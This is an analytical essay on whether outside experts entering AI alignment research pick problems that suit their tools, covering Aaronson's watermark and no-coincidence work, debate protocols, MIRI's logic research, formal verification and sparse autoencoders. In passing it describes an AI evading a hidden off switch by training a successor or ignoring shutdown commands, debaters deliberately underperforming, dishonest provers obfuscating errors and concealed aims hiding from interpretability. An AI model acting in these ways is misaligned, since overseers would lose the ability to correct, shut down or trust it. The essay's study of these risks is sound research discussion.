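The tools Aaronson already knew clearly influenced his choice. He told Filan that he had been looking for anything a theoretical computer scientist could contribute, and one of his stated requirements was that his field be able to help. But he would probably still call the problem important if someone with different training had to solve it, because he wants to be able to tell people and machines apart.

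Whether the watermark was relevant depends on which risk we consider. In 2022 Aaronson named plagiarism, propaganda and impersonation as his targets, and a watermark would make all three harder if companies adopted it. He chose the project before the release of ChatGPT made AI-written homework a public worry. If we judge the watermark by the risks he named at the start, it was relevant, so he wasn't streetlighting.

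The commenter who criticized Aaronson wanted the field to concentrate on catastrophic risks, and he thought that proposed legislation and companies' published safety commitments had done far more to address them than theoretical alignment research. By that standard, the watermark has low relevance, but so does most of the theory that other alignment researchers consider central. The comment is therefore a weak basis for singling out Aaronson.

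Someone worried about loss of control would still ask whether Aaronson had a better option. He had tried debate and got stuck. He thought highly of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, but its progress came from trial and error, and he thought OpenAI's hundreds of engineers would do that better than he could. The most plausible better option came from Paul Christiano, a former student, who was sending him drafts about eliciting latent knowledge and formalising heuristic arguments. Aaronson liked the drafts as a research programme but found the concepts extremely hard to formalise. This research wasn't a better option if he would almost certainly have made no progress on it, but nobody can say with confidence what his chances were.

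He also had a project at OpenAI that was directly about loss of control. Cryptographers had shown how to plant a secret trigger in certain small neural networks so that even someone who can read every parameter can't find it. Such triggers seem useful for sabotage, but in the 2022 lecture Aaronson proposed using one as an off switch that an AI couldn't locate in itself. He saw that an AI could get around this by training a successor that lacked the switch, or by adding a rule to ignore any command to shut down. By 2025 he was asking how even to define a trigger that an AI couldn't remove without damaging abilities it wanted to keep. This work used the same cryptographic tools as the watermark, so the tools alone don't explain why the watermark was less relevant to loss of control.

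A third idea from the lecture, which Aaronson called Minesweeper learning, is a better candidate for the streetlight effect. It concerns algorithms that must learn where a wrong query kills them, as a wrong click does in the computer game. In the comments on the lecture, Aaronson agreed that it had no obvious application to AI safety. He reasoned that someone asked how theoretical computer science could help people understand dangerous AI might first find out how it could help them understand anything dangerous. Here the field's methods determined the question, much as Kaplan's law of the instrument would predict. However, it was only an early idea, and he was open about its weakness.

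### A problem from alignment researchers

After leaving OpenAI, Aaronson used a three-year grant to build a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. One of the problems the group works on, the no-coincidence conjecture, came from Christiano and his colleagues at ARC.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this intuition into a precise question about reversible circuits. Such a circuit maps every string of 3n bits to a string of the same length, and never maps two different strings to the same one. The question concerns whether any input ending in n zeros produces an output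 that also ends in n zeros.

When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. A random circuit should therefore have about 1,000 matches. The chance of having none is around e^(−1024), a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros. ARC suspects that if a circuit has no matches, something in its structure explains why.

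The conjecture is that a fast program could check such explanations, given a circuit and a short hint about its structure. For every circuit with no matches, some hint would make the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no hint would. Allowing a few mistakes matters because if the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a famous claim that short proofs always exist for a large class of statements.

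In the AI version of the problem, the circuit is a neural network and the match is a catastrophic action. Developers would like to know that a network never takes such an action, but they can't try every input. If the conjecture holds for networks, then whenever a network never takes such an action, there is a reason it doesn't, and a program could check that reason quickly. ARC has said that if the conjecture is false, it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in the sense its research requires, and look for a new direction.

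Random neural networks are closer to real AI systems than random circuits are, but they don't always behave like random functions. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) works out when they do. This depends on the activation function, the rule each artificial neuron applies to its input. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Because its output is never negative, the network's responses to different inputs become correlated. For two unrelated inputs, the correlation is about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and it approaches 1 with more layers. A deep ReLU network gives nearly the same output whatever the input, so it makes no sense to ask whether the absence of a particular output is a coincidence.

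Dunbar and Aaronson proved that in very wide random networks the correlation falls toward zero with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU meets it only if 1/√(2π), about 0.4, is subtracted from its output. The proof relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width, and the width may have to grow exponentially with the depth.

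They left the conjecture itself open for both circuits and networks, and wrote that they were agnostic about the network version. Aaronson has since said that he is sceptical. He suspects that when a network happens to have no bad outputs, the reason will typically be inscrutable. He likes the question because either answer would reveal something about the prospects for interpretability.

The conjecture suits Aaronson's training as well as the watermark did. If the risk is loss of control, the case for its relevance is stronger than the watermark's, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has written down how an answer would affect its plans. In the plan that *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes, researchers would watch a model during training, record the structure it acquires, use that record to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, and train it further until the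 estimate was acceptably small. They would not have to wait for the catastrophic behaviour to appear in tests.

ARC is a long way from being able to do this. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC's researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of the structure they hope to record, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem concerns networks before training, but the danger comes from what training puts into them. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director nevertheless describes its agenda as a bet that attacks the core difficulties of alignment "head-on". A sceptic who doubts that can point to the step that seems weakest.

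Aaronson told Filan in 2023 that Christiano had always seen a much stronger link than he did between formalising heuristic arguments and aligning AI, and that he would love to think about the question even if it had nothing to do with alignment. He was more confident that the watermark would be useful in practice. The conjecture therefore looks more like streetlighting than the watermark does if we judge by his motives, but less like it if we judge by relevance to loss of control.

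The streetlight effect may still apply even though alignment researchers supplied the problem. Christiano took Aaronson's course on quantum complexity theory at MIT and did his doctoral research in quantum computing before he moved to alignment. He and his colleagues may favour problems of this kind partly because of that training. If so, Aaronson accepted a problem chosen partly because it suited training similar to his own. Still, Christiano has spent years on alignment, so he has had far more chance than a newcomer to learn which problems matter.

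### The "theory consulting shop"

Aaronson now invites others to choose problems for him. In December 2025, he offered his group as "a sort of theory consulting shop for the AI alignment community" and asked for any computer science problem motivated by alignment. When a reader complained that watermarks and hidden triggers were closer to coercion than to alignment, he asked for problems nearer to the critical path.

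Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, had already posed a question to Aaronson. Researchers trying to understand a trained model might learn more if they also had the full record of its training, but that record is enormous. Neyman asked whether there is always a summary that is just as useful as the record, is not much longer than the description of the model itself, and can be computed efficiently. Aaronson found a possible counterexample based on RSA, a widely used encryption method. In the example, a short summary exists, but computing it appears to require factoring a very large number.

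With this arrangement, someone who has a view about how AI will fail chooses the problem, and the theorists judge whether they can solve it. That should make the work more relevant, because theorists choosing on their own tend to sort problems by what theory can do. For example, Stony Brook University's abstract for Aaronson's lecture *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment* lists watermarking, interpretability and guarantees about model behavior on unfamiliar inputs as areas where theory could contribute, but doesn't indicate which would reduce the danger most.

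But a consulting shop can only take problems that somebody has already made precise. ARC has many of these, and *A Mike's-Eye View* describes them as well suited to "parcelling out" to academics. It describes the question of what an AI should be aligned to as the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. It says that working on this question productively takes a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent grasp of alignment as a whole, and few people have both. The question is close to the one Sutskever used to ask in the weekly calls, and nobody has yet turned it into a problem that Aaronson's group could solve.

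## Which other cases are offered, and do they hold up?

Aaronson's consulting shop depends on the assumption that an alignment problem can be restated in theoretical computer science without losing what made it matter. Researchers have also brought interactive proofs, mathematical logic, formal verification and neuroscience into alignment, and in each case critics think the restated problem left out something important.

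### Interactive proofs and debate

The theorems that OpenAI hoped to apply to AI systems concern interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a much stronger prover. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So if he gets 20 right in a row, she has good reason to believe him, even though she still can't see the colours.

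Complexity theorists proved around 1990 that this kind of questioning works for PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof turns the prover's claim into a statement about polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. Aaronson objected that nobody knows how to express an AI's good behaviour mathematically.

Debate avoids part of this objection by treating human judgement as a black box, which theorists call an oracle. The judge has to recognise whether a small step is right, but nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. The method behind the PSPACE theorem no longer works, because nobody can turn a black box into a polynomial, but making two provers compete covers the same class of problems.

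*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a simple protocol of this kind. Suppose an AI has to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. No formula defines a clear flaw. The AI writes out every step of its review, including its prediction of what a human expert would say about each study. A second AI points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the step is right, the first AI wins. Otherwise, the second does. A dishonest review must contain at least one wrong step for the second AI to point to, and an honest review contains none. The judge therefore makes only one judgement, even if the review contains 10,000.

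The drawback is that the first AI has to write out everything in steps a person could judge, and it may have reached its answer by shortcuts people can't follow. If making the argument followable squares the number of steps, an answer that took the AI a million steps needs a trillion. An obvious remedy is to let the AI state its argument in large chunks and break down only the chunk its opponent challenges.

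People found the flaw in this remedy by trying it. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 about experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to give a long, plausible, false argument whose mistake neither debater could locate. If the honest debater said there must be a mistake somewhere, the liar would ask where it was. Barnes had quickly found and fixed several other weaknesses, but she got stuck on this one, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

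A clean example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can establish that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest AI claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Both AIs know that exactly one of the ten claims about ranges is false, but neither can tell which.

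*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the job of the second AI, the estimator, from finding the mistake to assigning a probability to each claim. The first AI, the prover, then has to pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator gives each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true one, on which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the mistake again in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point. The prover's reward depends on how far off the estimate is, so it gets very little for hiding the mistake.

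An estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can do this against any dishonest prover if each round involves only a few claims. The bound on the extra work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

Honest provers get a weaker guarantee, because an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. The guarantee covers only stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim about the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. In a correct proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, a 1% doubt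 about each step could add up to complete doubt about the result, so the protocol may reject the proof. The protocol therefore suits scattered empirical evidence better than the long deductions that mathematicians like, so theorists who only wanted to keep doing mathematics would be unlikely to choose it.

An advantage of a well-posed problem is that people can discover they were wrong about it. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors, from Berkeley and Austin, found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

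This is the best answer debate researchers have to Aaronson's objection, but it is only partial. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out what else would have to be true. Human judges, or simulations of them, must reliably reward correct answers. The debaters must not deliberately avoid good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, and the team doesn't know how to guarantee that. The AI must work where a few mistakes would do little harm. The sketch covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, and excludes those that involve value judgements. Debate could therefore help people find out whether a research paper is correct, but the sketch doesn't address what an AI should want.

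Irving himself considers human bias a big issue. Debate is a shortcut for a huge computation in which people would judge every branch of an argument. If people are systematically biased, the full computation would give the wrong answer, and debate would reproduce it. He worries particularly about safety research done by AI systems, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. He also told 80,000 Hours that nobody has a good solution to obfuscated arguments, although he co-authored the protocol designed to mitigate them.

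The debate programme as a whole doesn't meet the three conditions for streetlighting. The problem does fit the researchers' tools, but Irving is hardly an outside expert, having worked on training language models at OpenAI and DeepMind. He also has a reason for using theory that doesn't depend on his taste. He says current models can argue back and forth for only a couple of turns before their accuracy collapses, so experiments on them reveal little about debates between much more capable systems. If the programme succeeded completely, people could get correct answers from systems that know more than they do, at least on questions they could judge with unlimited time. Anyone who fears that oversight will fail should consider that relevant.

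The streetlight criticism has more force against some of the individual work on debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem a debate of reasonable length can settle, the number of things the judge must check grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of checks. But these problems include some on which, as far as anyone knows, an honest debater would need more computing power than any AI could have. The theorem also addresses the judge's workload, which was not where Barnes got stuck. UK AISI now asks complexity theorists when oversight methods have desirable equilibria and when such methods are provably impossible, and those questions are closer to the difficulty Barnes ran into.

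### Logic and decision theory at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began with a worry about self-improvement. If an advanced AI rewrites itself or builds a successor, how can it be sure that the successor will keep its goals? In the early 2010s, MIRI's researchers studied this question using an idealised agent that acts only on what it can prove. Ideally, such an agent would prove that whatever its successor proves is true.

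Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, limits which successors an agent can fully trust. If a formal system can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. A system that could prove this sentence for every P could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. In the simplest version of the set-up, the agent can fully trust only a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own, so the systems would get weaker with each generation.

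Löb's theorem also has a more encouraging use in decision theory. Two programs play a game in which each gains by betraying the other, and each can read the other's code. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They do cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. That conditional statement is provable in the programs' own logic, so by Löb's theorem a proof that they cooperate exists.

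MIRI's mathematics is lovely, but reviewers disagreed about whether it would make AI safer. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had its advisers and outside academics assess several of MIRI's papers. After this review it had strong reservations about the research, but gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher had strongly praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall but thought the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

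The translation into logic kept the worry about successors but dropped the question of where goals come from, because the idealised agent has its goals written down from the start. A neural network gets whatever goals it has through training, and its developers can't read them directly from the network. Someone who thinks the main danger lies in training could accept all of MIRI's theorems and be just as worried.

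Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose alignment research MIRI used to support, makes a different criticism. She thinks any serious approach to alignment needs the mathematical theory of agents that MIRI was seeking, but that MIRI neglected existing work, particularly in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. In her metaphor, it looked for nails when it should have been looking for hammers, which is the mistake Kaplan illustrated with the small boy and his hammer. A critic could say the same of Kosoy, whose own programme relies heavily on learning theory, but learning theory at least deals with systems that acquire their behaviour from data.

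MIRI has largely given up on solving the problem this way. People who still defend the research argue mostly from the history of science. Before Newton, they say, motion looked far too messy to be explained by a theory as short as his. They add that a deep theory of agents might apply to systems much more capable than today's, where engineering fixes could fail. Sceptics reply that intelligence may be too complicated for such a theory, and that any theory simple enough to prove things about will leave out most of what matters. The history can't settle this, because subjects that stayed messy don't become famous examples. One early contributor, whom the paper on cooperating programs credits with its main result, now sees little connection between this field and the AI systems that companies are building, though he calls the work extremely fun and says he loves doing it.

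That remark describes one man's motives, although it sounds like a confession of streetlighting. MIRI as an institution started from a risk and then looked for mathematics to address it, and the work was relevant by MIRI's own view of that risk. Kosoy's criticism also reveals a gap in the three-condition test, which is about whether a researcher could have chosen a more relevant problem. She thinks MIRI had roughly the right problem but used the wrong tools, and that mistake can waste as many years as choosing the wrong problem.

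### Proofs about the physical world

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, whereas testing can only sample the inputs. Engineers already use it on cryptographic software and parts of operating systems, which makes it appealing for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed extending it to what an AI does in the world. The scheme needs a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that, according to the model, the AI's actions will meet the specification. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme.

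Critics object that nobody has an adequate model of the world to verify against. An engineer can prove that a controller will always keep the water in a tank below ten metres, given the maximum inflow and the time it takes to close the valve. The proof no longer holds if the sensor sticks, unless the model allows for stuck sensors. A careful engineer can list most of the ways a tank can fail, but if an AI writes emails, the model would have to predict what the people who read them might believe and do. The specification is just as hard, since somebody has to define harm in the model's terms. Aaronson's complaint about interactive proofs is therefore stronger here, because a verifier can't rely on a human judge to recognise a bad step.

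Defenders answer that the model can be inexact if it treats anything uncertain as possibly dangerous, and that the proof can bound the probability of harm instead of showing that harm is impossible. They would also begin with systems whose physics people understand, such as a power grid, and have AI help write the models. This is a reasonable answer for a power grid, but a model of a general-purpose assistant's environment that is cautious enough to trust might rule out nearly everything useful.

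Even researchers who like theory doubt that anyone will prove a superintelligence safe before it is built. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, describes such a proof as an ideal and says people will probably have to settle for much less. It hopes to prove that certain training methods would converge on safe behaviour under stated assumptions, but it doesn't aim to prove this for neural networks themselves.

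Dalrymple and colleagues haven't overlooked the difficulty, since the world model is one of the three parts of their proposal. But a verification expert who joins such a project will be tempted to work on the verifier, which is familiar, instead of the world model, which is forbidding. If she spends five years making proofs faster while nobody can write a model worth proving things about, she has fallen for the streetlight effect. This wouldn't be true if she worked on grid controllers because she feared grid accidents. However, a safe grid controller would do little about an AI that persuades an engineer to switch the controller off.

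### Methods from neuroscience

Neuroscience is an uneven fit for interpretability, even though neuroscientists seem to have the easiest move of all because they already study networks of neurons. Nora and Dusan, who ran the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship for researchers from other fields, published anonymous comments from their final survey. One fellow had learned that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over one-to-one, and that some "might not translate to anything useful in interpretability". The same fellow thought population geometry was a good candidate.

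The comment reports one person's impression after three months, and the organisers chose which comments to publish. Still, the difference has a plausible explanation. Much of neuroscience consists of ways to cope with poor access to the brain. An electrode picks up a small number of cells in a noisy brain, and no animal can repeat exactly the same moment. A researcher with an artificial network can record every neuron, run the same input as often as she likes and change any connection, so she doesn't need methods for overcoming a shortage of data.

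Population geometry can still be useful to her, because even a full record of a network's activity doesn't show what the activity means. The method looks for structure in that record by treating the activity of a thousand neurons as a single point in a thousand-dimensional space and studying the shape that the points form as the input changes. One of the 2023 fellows, Nischal Mainali, applied geometric methods of this sort to large language models.

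Sparse coding is an import that has gone much further. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field wrote a program that learned to build images from a large dictionary of elements, using only a few for each image. The elements it learned resembled the edges and bars that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 2023 interpretability researchers began applying the same principle to language models, where a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Their tool, the sparse autoencoder, represents the neurons' activity as a combination of a few features from a much larger set, and people can label many of those features.

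The borrowed method worked because it addresses a problem that brains and language models share: meaning is spread across many neurons at once. It is less clear whether the method makes AI safer. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and cut back its work on them. An overseer who fears deception also needs to know whether the features she can name include the ones that matter, because a concealed aim could lie in network activity that a dictionary of 10,000 features fails to capture.

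Taking up sparse coding was not a case of the streetlight effect, since a method that could read a network's aims would be highly relevant and nobody could have known in 2023 how close this one would come to doing that. The effect would apply if researchers kept refining the dictionaries only because they keep producing new features.

### What survives the translation

Every formal version of a problem leaves something out, or it would be no easier to study than the original. The stronger imports are those whose formal version keeps the hard part of the problem. Here too, the test of relevance is whether somebody could solve the formal version completely and leave the original worry exactly as it was. The physicist who replaced concealed aims with the timing of abrupt changes in training could do so and still leave the worry about concealed aims untouched. A complete solution for debate would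 reduce the original worry because overseers would be able to check answers that they can't check now, even if biased judges remained a danger.

A translation can also improve. The early theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which left out the possibility that an honest debater can't find the mistake in an opponent's argument. Barnes's experiments exposed the omission, and the theorists changed the model to include that possibility. The change made their theorems weaker and harder to prove, so someone who cared only about what the tools could do would have had no reason to make it.

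A critic can apply the check without guessing at anyone's motives, but like any judgement of relevance, it depends on a view of how AI is likely to fail. Passing it also doesn't make work more likely to succeed. MIRI was still addressing a hard question about successors when it turned to logic, but years of effort produced theorems and no method that the developers of today's systems could use.

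## How common is it, and which newcomers are most prone to it?

No published study seems to have measured how often outside experts entering alignment pick problems that suit their tools over more relevant ones. People in the field still make confident claims about it, and they disagree about who is most at risk. Wentworth thinks physicists do better than the typical newcomer, while Yudkowsky expects little from people who became prominent in other fields. Outside AI, researchers have studied related questions, such as how scientists' citations change when they switch topics.

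### How much of the field is under the lamp?

The boldest estimate is Wentworth's claim in *The Field of AI Alignment* that "the large majority" of AI safety researchers and activists are searching under the streetlight. He takes this as given, and the closest he comes to describing a sample is a later remark about "the large majority of the people I talk to". He doesn't say how many people that is or how he met them. He also decided for himself which problems are hard and who was avoiding them, so another observer could have had the same conversations and reached a very different estimate.

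Even if he is right about the field, we can't infer how common the streetlight effect is among outside experts. Most of the people he has in mind are recent graduates, who have few tools, so familiar tools mostly didn't drive their choice of problem, however irrelevant their work is. The outside experts he discusses are the physicists, and he exempts them.

Other estimates depend heavily on who counts as working on alignment. In *PSA*, two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment write that almost nobody is working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They can name only ARC, a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered researchers at universities or on their own. One person replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting much of the research on today's models, including interpretability and the study of how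 models generalise. The two sides disagree more about what to call alignment work than about what people are doing. Another reader asked why the list included debate research at Google DeepMind if it left out other work on current systems.

The two writers add that they aren't calling any of this a mistake. People who test models for dangerous abilities or work on policy aren't trying to align a superintelligence, and they may have good reasons for that. We can't use the number of people working on one problem to work out how many of the others chose badly.

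*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives an older count of about 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable. By its account, barely any of the 300 were working on the core difficulties, and many were doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models. Wentworth's main examples of people who do make progress on the hard problems, however, come from a theory conference. If each critic praises people whom the other would dismiss, their agreement that most of the field has gone wrong is very weak evidence that it has.

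One organiser of the conference, ILIAD, was flattered by Wentworth's post but objected to it. The organiser called blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly and defended sparse autoencoders, debate and even frightening demonstrations of AI misbehaviour, which may influence policy more than a long conceptual essay would. The organiser thought theory might be crucial but might also come too late. This objection deserves more weight than most because Wentworth had praised the organiser's own work.

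We can't settle the matter by counting objections, though, because Wentworth had asked critics to take their arguments about particular research elsewhere, and some people keep their disagreements to themselves. After Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment admitted that he had written a list of disagreements and kept it private, partly for fear of looking like a self-important newcomer with a shallow grasp of the field.

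Many important-looking questions may also go unstudied because the field is small. One participant in a related discussion guessed that between 100 and 1,000 people in the world work on interpretability as their main job. A gap in the research may therefore only mean that nobody has had time to study the question yet. To identify streetlighting, we would need to know that people considered the question and passed it over for something easier.

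### Physicists, prodigies and famous experts

Wentworth blames the field's condition mainly on recruitment. He says most newcomers in recent years came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The clubs attracted science and engineering students who were fairly ordinary, as were their universities, and he thinks such students lack the skill to see where to start on the hard problems. He puts the necessary level at roughly that of a physics postdoc, though he doesn't consider the degree itself necessary and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He doubts that a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, gives comparable general skill. He has tried training people and now thinks nothing can replace years of technical study.

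His evidence is his experience with physicists and with the crowd at ILIAD. He writes that they mostly didn't seem likely to flinch, because they could see ways to attack the problems, and many were making progress. But people who attend a conference on alignment theory have usually found something in the field they want to work on. He wouldn't have met physicists there who looked at the field for a month, saw no way to make progress and went back to physics.

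Wentworth also credits the ILIAD crowd for signs of progress that he discounts in Bob, the imaginary newcomer who works on debate. Bob, too, feels that he is making progress and has outputs to show for it. Wentworth would reply that Bob is working on the wrong problem. He may be right, but then the claim that physicists do better depends on his view of which problems matter, and someone with a different view could conclude that the physicists are making Bob's mistake.

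In the discussion below his post, Wentworth explained that he had singled out physics partly because of physicists' intelligence, but mostly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. He wrote that people usually see a foothold on a hard problem when it reminds them of something they already know, and they then try the tools that worked there.

It is surprising that Wentworth expects physicists to rescue the field through the same habit of mind that produces the streetlight effect. Kaplan's psychologists also saw pilot selection as something their tools could handle, as the law of the instrument predicts. Breadth might save Wentworth's argument, because a person with twenty methods is more likely to have one that really fits, and has less reason to bend the problem until one does. If so, specialists known for a single method would be most at risk, and a young physicist with broad training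 might be safer than her famous supervisor.

Yudkowsky is harsher about famous people. Item 40 of *AGI Ruin* argues that "geniuses" from fields where everyone can quickly tell good results from bad may not do equally great work without that feedback. He adds that they chose a field where their talent would be easy to recognise, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere, and that they probably lack whatever it takes to do good alignment work, because it is rare. He concludes that nobody can just pay such people $5 million each and expect great alignment work. They probably won't know where the real difficulties lie, and neither they nor their funders will be able to tell good work from bad.

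The argument about feedback is the best of these. Success in a field that corrects people quickly is weak evidence about how they will do in one that doesn't. The argument about their choice of field is much weaker, at least for older experts. A physicist who is 55 today chose physics in the 1990s, when there was hardly any alignment research to choose instead, so we can't infer much from her decision about whether she would pass over an important problem now. Yudkowsky gives reasons for his prediction in item 40 but doesn't name any expert who tried and failed.

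He also concedes that very talented people have better odds than a random person if they are genuinely interested and have done their reading, especially if they are still in their twenties. A few items later, he imagines a world that handles AI well, in which half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress, so he has no objection to physicists as such. He may have picked string theorists because they have hardly any experiments to correct them.

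Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree less than they first appear to. Wentworth would at once recruit a 29-year-old physics postdoc who has read widely about alignment and cares about it, and Yudkowsky would grudgingly give her better odds than most. Wentworth's praise of physicists is also conditional, since he says they see footholds once they understand the hard parts. Suppose that only one physicist in 20 ever reaches that understanding, and that nearly all who do can make progress. Both men would then be right, because Wentworth would meet the successful ones at conferences, while a funder who hired 20 celebrated physicists would be disappointed with 19 of them.

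They would still disagree about whether explaining the problem to the other 19 would help. In item 39, Yudkowsky says he finds it hard to feel hopeful about anyone who had to wait for somebody else's argument to notice the difficulties. The graduate student with the private list called this view insane and pointed out that nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change themselves. The objection seems right to both methodologists and laymen in most fields, but Yudkowsky would answer that most fields have textbooks that reliably identify the problem.

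The commenter who called Aaronson's work at OpenAI streetlight research had tried recruiting for talent himself. Around 2022 he organised the Von Neumann Symposium on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. He sought out medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from the École normale supérieure, which he considers France's best school. He reported that this didn't work. He said the people who lasted in the field were motivated, had read Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, thought carefully and were willing to share their work online. He predicted that few people in a room full of skilled physicists would care about the problem, and that those few wouldn't produce good work.

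Unlike most people in this dispute, he tried something and watched what happened. But he gave no figures for how many people came or what became of them, and he had no comparison group. Looking only at who succeeded can also mislead. Suppose 20 prizewinners and 400 other people try alignment, and 10% of the prizewinners and 3% of the others do good work. Then 12 of the 14 successful people would have no prizes, even though each prizewinner was more than three times as likely to succeed.

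The commenter also saw little correlation between very high IQ and good work in the long run. Selection could produce that too. If ability and later quality had a correlation of 0.5 among everyone who might enter the field, and both followed a bell curve, the correlation within the most able 2% would be only about 0.19. A recruiter who meets mainly very able people will see a weak correlation because those people differ little in ability.

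He expected critics to say his recruits were too young, but he thought even his limited experience was better evidence than Wentworth's speculation. Their age still matters a great deal to the dispute, because Wentworth wants people with years of technical study. A brilliant 20-year-old has the raw ability but hasn't learned the twenty methods. Another commenter, apparently involved in the same recruiting efforts, added that they hadn't found doctoral students to work on alignment but hadn't tried to. The symposium is therefore some evidence against recruiting on ability alone, but almost no evidence about physics postdocs.

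It also didn't test for streetlighting, because the organiser had already picked a hard problem for his guests. The disappointment was that they didn't keep working on it. Someone who goes back to pure mathematics after a weekend on corrigibility has left alignment rather than switched to an easier problem within it.

The recruiter and Yudkowsky have little in common here, but they agree that talent needs to come with interest in the problem and a good deal of reading. Another reader of Wentworth's post added a willingness to remain confused, mentioning that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory. Somebody sensibly replied that such examples leave out the obsessed people who made no progress.

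### What researchers have measured elsewhere

There are large datasets on scientists who change research direction, but not on those who move into alignment. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 were from their authors' earlier work, by comparing the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited before. Of the papers closest to the author's earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest away. This penalty for moving further away had grown over five decades. It also appeared among scientists who switched to COVID-19 research, where the new problem was plainly urgent.

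This fits the suspicion that academic incentives push experts toward familiar tools. A physicist choosing between a routine calculation and an unfamiliar study of deception can expect more citations from the calculation. But the same numbers also fit a more charitable explanation, that people do worse work when they move far from their expertise. If so, sticking to familiar work could be good judgement.

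Whether the nearby problem is the better choice depends on how much the problems differ in importance. The two percentages differ by a factor of about 3.4. If they were chances of a useful result, the distant problem would be the better choice whenever it was more than 3.4 times as important. People who worry about losing control of AI often think that problems differ by far more than that. But treating the percentages this way is a big assumption, because citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, not whether it reduces any risk, and a precise answer to an irrelevant question can attract hundreds of citations.

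Another difficulty is how Hill and colleagues measure distance. A physicist who moves into alignment but keeps citing physics journals would score close to 0, the same as people who stayed in physics, even though she might be a clear example of the streetlight effect. A colleague who spent two years learning how language models are trained, as the first physicist's critics recommend, would score much higher. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version of the study, the evaluator praised the data but questioned the use of journals instead of fields. The evaluator also thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting, and that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the penalty.

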